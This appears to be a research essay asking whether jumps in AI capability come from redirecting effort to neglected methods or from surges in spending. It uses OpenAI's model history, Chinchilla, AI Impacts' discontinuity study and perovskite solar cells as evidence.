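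Christiano explains methods that seem to come from nowhere by saying that innovations start small and become more like an industry as they grow (Christiano and colleagues). The Wright brothers' airplane had to get much better before it mattered, which is also why so few people were working on it. Observers should then have some warning before a new method overtakes an old one. OpenAI's researchers had this warning because they could watch early versions of o1 improve. The model looked like a leap to outsiders partly because OpenAI kept that progress secret until it announced o1.

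### Earlier redirections in language modelling

Pretraining was once a small line of research too. OpenAI trained GPT-1 in 2018 on eight graphics chips for a month, using about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP by its own figures. Its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, used about 800 times as much, or 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, over ten months. GPT-3, trained two years after GPT-1, used about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, nearly five times as much as the Dota project.

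The change brought large gains. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 correctly answered 4.1% of a set of questions taken from Google searches, and that GPT-3 answered 14.6%, or 29.9% when the prompt included worked examples. OpenAI was also getting richer, so what looks like redirection may partly reflect higher total spending. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, between GPT-2 and GPT-3. All of the Dota project's compute would have covered about a fifth of GPT-3's training. When Yudkowsky brought up the change in quality from GPT-2 to GPT-3, Christiano replied that OpenAI had spent 100 times more, "a lot more money".

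In early 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had trained to follow instructions using sample answers and human ratings. Reinforcement learning for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, took 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. Human raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT, built with similar methods, in November 2022.

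This is the closest precedent for reasoning training, since a cheap late stage of training made much better use of an expensive base model. But the gain was of a different kind, because raters judged how well a model did what they asked. The tuning slightly lowered scores on some standard tests of language ability.

The cleanest comparison comes from DeepMind, which in 2022 changed how it divided a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. Its Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its Chinchilla model used about the same compute but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with Gopher's 60%. Until then, labs had been making models larger without training them on enough text. The whole gain came from dividing the compute better, but that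 compute still went to pretraining rather than to a neglected method.

### Two surges in spending

GPT-4, released in March 2023, is the best case for total spending as the source of a capability jump. OpenAI used roughly 100 times as much training compute as for GPT-3, on what was already its main line of research. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later said the model had cost more than $100 million. The score on the MMLU benchmark rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4. The researchers also used much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's error in predicting text, so at least that part of the gain followed a known curve.

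Besides increasing compute, OpenAI had improved its data and added instruction training, and it never published GPT-4's design. GPT-3.5, an intermediate model, had already reached 70%. Even so, GPT-4 is hard to explain mainly as a shift to neglected work. Competitors needed about a year to catch up, partly because few of them could yet pay for a training run of that size.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to mixed reactions. The model may have used around ten times GPT-4's compute and cost at least $130 million. In OpenAI's own tests, it scored 71.4% on difficult science questions and 36.7% on the AIME mathematics exam, compared with 53.6% and 9.3% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small and much cheaper reasoning model, scored 79.7% and 87.3%. OpenAI charged 30 times as much for GPT-4.5's input tokens as for GPT-4o's, and within two months it said it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API.

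GPT-4.5 would have looked like a respectable return on spending in 2023, but it looked wasteful in 2025 because a cheaper way to improve models had appeared. It scored about 10 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo, which is more than a year of progress at the pre-2024 rate. Reasoning training added 5.5 to 7.5 points to models whose base model is known, and for R1 it cost under $300,000. That figure isn't equivalent to GPT-4.5's cost, because it excludes building the base model and GPT-4.5's cost includes it.

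The table puts the same questions to each case.

| Case | Budget before | What changed | Gain | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 2012 to 2017 | Small projects | Large team, far more compute | About ten years of progress | New neural-network methods |
| OpenAI's pretraining, 2018 to 2020 | 1/800 of the Dota project's compute | About 3,800 times more compute | 4.1% to 14.6% on search questions (GPT-2 to GPT-3) | $1 billion from Microsoft |
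| Instruction training, 2022 | Small | A stage costing 1.6% of pretraining compute | Raters preferred a model 1/100 the size | Human examples and rankings |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | Same as after | Smaller model, more text | 60% to 67.5% on MMLU | Little |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Already the main line | About 100 times more compute | 43.9% to 86.4% on MMLU | Better data, instruction training |
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | Already the main line | Perhaps ten times more compute | About 10 index points over GPT-4 Turbo | Later training methods |

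Redirection and larger budgets each produced at least one clear success in these six cases. Cheap gains came mostly from redirection, but the largest single improvement in a general model came from a surge in spending. The cases can't establish which is more common, because they are well known for having worked or, for GPT-4.5, for having cost so much.

### Redirections that yielded little

The Dota project was itself a redirection, towards reinforcement learning in games. OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019, but it could only play Dota, and OpenAI did not turn it into a product. OpenAI also invested in robotics, and its robot hand solved a Rubik's cube in 2019. The company had closed the robotics team by 2021, partly because other areas offered far more data to learn from.

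Google's work on designing neural networks automatically is another example. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used reinforcement learning to search for better designs, training up to 800 candidate networks at once on 800 graphics chips. On a standard test with small images, the resulting network had an error rate of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than the best comparable human design. Two years later, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that a well-run random search could compete with leading methods of this kind.

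Even these cases aren't pure failures. Pachocki worked on the Dota project before he helped lead o1, and the experience of running reinforcement learning on thousands of machines may have been useful later. A redirection can look worthless for years and then contribute to something else, so any count of successes and failures depends on when it is made.

Most failed redirections never become public, so a bet on neglected work looks safer than it is. The missing failures also make redirection look like the cause of jumps when it may just be common. Suppose a lab's history has 20 periods, and the 4 that contain a jump all began with a redirection. If the lab redirected effort in only 5 periods, the probability of this happening by chance is about 0.1%. If it redirected effort in 16, the probability is 38%, and the pattern is very weak evidence that redirection causes jumps. If Redwood Research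 is right that labs revise their priorities all the time, they are near the second case. A fair test would need a list of redirections made before the results were known, and no lab has published one.

### AI Impacts' study of sudden progress

The widest search for jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020), which covers technology in general. The researchers looked for moments when a technology moved far ahead of its trend. They gathered around ninety suggestions (AI Impacts, *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*), many of them from questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). They then examined 38 trends in 21 areas, including ship sizes, explosives and computer chess.

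The researchers measured each jump by how many years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention brings it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They ignored discontinuities under ten years and called those over a hundred years large. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the break to be convincing.

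AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities equal to ten or more years of progress, produced by 63 events. Only ten events produced a convincing discontinuity of over a hundred years. On average, these very large jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend, so most progress came from elsewhere. AI Impacts stresses that it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so even these figures are at best a loose upper limit for technology in general.

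A redirection can transform a field without producing a jump large enough to meet this standard's ten-year minimum. Reasoning models would fall far short, because their initial gain in general ability was about a year. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that turned the field towards deep learning in 2012, would also fall short. It used a method that most researchers in the area had ignored, and it misclassified about 15% of images in a major contest, compared with 26% for the next-best entry. But AI Impacts found that it was less than ten years ahead of the contest's short earlier trend.

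The study's main evidence on neglect is which kinds of measure jumped. AI Impacts separated features, which are good to have but not the main purpose of the work, from measures close to that purpose. Among measures of products, features such as ship size had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, while performance measures such as cotton cleaned per worker had 0.3. The crowded-field argument predicts this difference, because people work less hard on things that aren't their main goal. However, there are only six performance trends, and AI Impacts did not choose them at random.

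Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, because they used a source of energy that chemical explosives could not. They also came from redirecting part of a very large budget. Christiano estimates that the Manhattan Project took a couple of percent of total munitions spending in the US, which accounted for about 35% of the world's. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, so the jump is not evident once cost is included.

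The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, put the speed of the crossing 351 years ahead of its trend. Airplanes had been getting faster for years, but that didn't speed up the crossing until one could fly far enough to reach the other side. Reasoning training may have passed a similar threshold once steady spending on pretraining had made base models good enough to learn from it.

High-temperature superconductors fit the neglect explanation better. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller at IBM found superconductivity in a type of ceramic that few others had considered. In 1987 a related material raised the record temperature by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. Yearly improvement also rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees as other laboratories turned to these materials. Epoch AI's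 data on reasoning models has the same pattern of a jump accompanied by faster improvement.

### Perovskites within solar research

Solar cells offer a closer comparison, because solar research was already well funded when a neglected material began to improve rapidly. Most panels are made of silicon. The best laboratory efficiency of silicon cells, meaning the share of the light's energy they turn into electricity, rose very slowly after the 1990s. In 2009 Akihiro Kojima, Tsutomu Miyasaka and colleagues in Japan reported cells with an efficiency of 3.8% that used perovskites, a family of crystals that are cheap to make. The cells contained a liquid that quickly destroyed the crystals, and few groups followed up the work.

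In 2012 two teams replaced the liquid electrolyte in perovskite solar cells with a solid material, and one of them, led by Henry Snaith at Oxford, reported an efficiency of 10.9%. Researchers and funding then moved quickly into perovskites.

| Year | Perovskite record | Points gained per year since previous row | Silicon record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.8% | – | 25.0% |
| 2012 | 10.9% | 2.4 | 25.0% |
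| 2014 | 20.1% | 4.6 | 25.6% |
| 2019 | 25.2% | 1.0 | 26.7% |
| 2024 | 26.7% | 0.3 | 27.3% |

The cells' efficiency had nearly tripled before many researchers entered the field, so the better idea came before the money. Progress was fastest in the two years after they entered, then slowed. The slowdown is consistent with the crowded-field argument, but the cells were also getting closer to a physical limit, which would have slowed progress at any level of funding.

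Perovskite solar cells gained more efficiency in five years than silicon had in several decades, but silicon stayed ahead, so perovskites did not raise the record for ordinary single-layer cells. They advanced the field when combined with silicon, because a layer of perovskite on top captures light that silicon uses poorly. These combined cells reached 28% efficiency in 2018, beating the best silicon cell, and 34.6% in 2024. It took nine years to get from Miyasaka's first perovskite cells to a result that silicon alone could not match, whereas OpenAI's reasoning models led in math on the day they appeared. Software takes less time than a new material to go from a laboratory result to the best product available.

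People who buy solar panels care more about price than efficiency, however. The price of panels fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2020, almost entirely through improvements to silicon panels, as factories grew and manufacturers learned from making more of them. So although much of this well-funded field's recent progress in laboratory efficiency came from perovskites, a neglected material, nearly all of the fall in price came from greater spending on silicon.

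### How a large budget makes redirection faster

Redirection and total spending may be complementary explanations for capability jumps. A lab with many chips can expand a small line of research within weeks, while a lab with few chips can't, however well it chooses its research. For example, running 100 times as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero needed would take about 10 million chip-hours. A lab with 1,000 chips would have to use all of them for 14 months. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024, and a tenth of those could supply the same chip-hours in ten days. A real run would take longer because chips sit idle while the longest solutions finish, but the difference between the labs would remain.

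OpenAI's stock of chips had grown fourfold during 2024. Suppose, since the real shares are secret, that reasoning went from 1% of them to 10% in the same year:

| | 100,000 chips in total | 400,000 chips in total |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning gets 1% | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Reasoning gets 10% | 10,000 | 40,000 |

The team gains 39,000 chips. Redirection alone would have added 9,000 and growth alone 3,000. The other 27,000 required both, and no calculation can divide them fairly between the two causes. The causes are easier to compare as multipliers, since redirection multiplied the team's compute by ten and growth multiplied it by four. But redirection soon reaches a limit, because a line of research that starts with 1% of the chips can grow at most 100-fold by taking chips from others. After that, it can grow only as fast as the lab does.

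This complicates the crowded-field argument, because a rich industry should contain fewer neglected opportunities but can exploit any that remain much faster. In his conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano allows that progress could be faster than he expects if automated AI research turned out to resemble Go, with investment going from a few individuals to $10 billion from Google within a few years. In an industry as rich as today's, leaps from neglected work could be both rarer and larger than in the past.

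A lab does not always need a large stock of chips. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips, which hundreds of organizations could have afforded. But DeepSeek already had a strong base model and knew from o1 that the approach worked. OpenAI had neither advantage at the start. A large budget helps most when nobody knows which experiment will succeed, because it lets a lab run many at once.

Success with a small line of research can also attract the money for the next surge. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI five months after GPT-2 was announced, and made another investment, reportedly worth $10 billion, two months after ChatGPT was released. Christiano observed in 2021 that new results were already helping AI developers raise tens of billions of dollars. GPT-4 belongs under total spending in the table above, but OpenAI might not have had the money to train it if it hadn't moved compute into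 language models when they were still a minor project.
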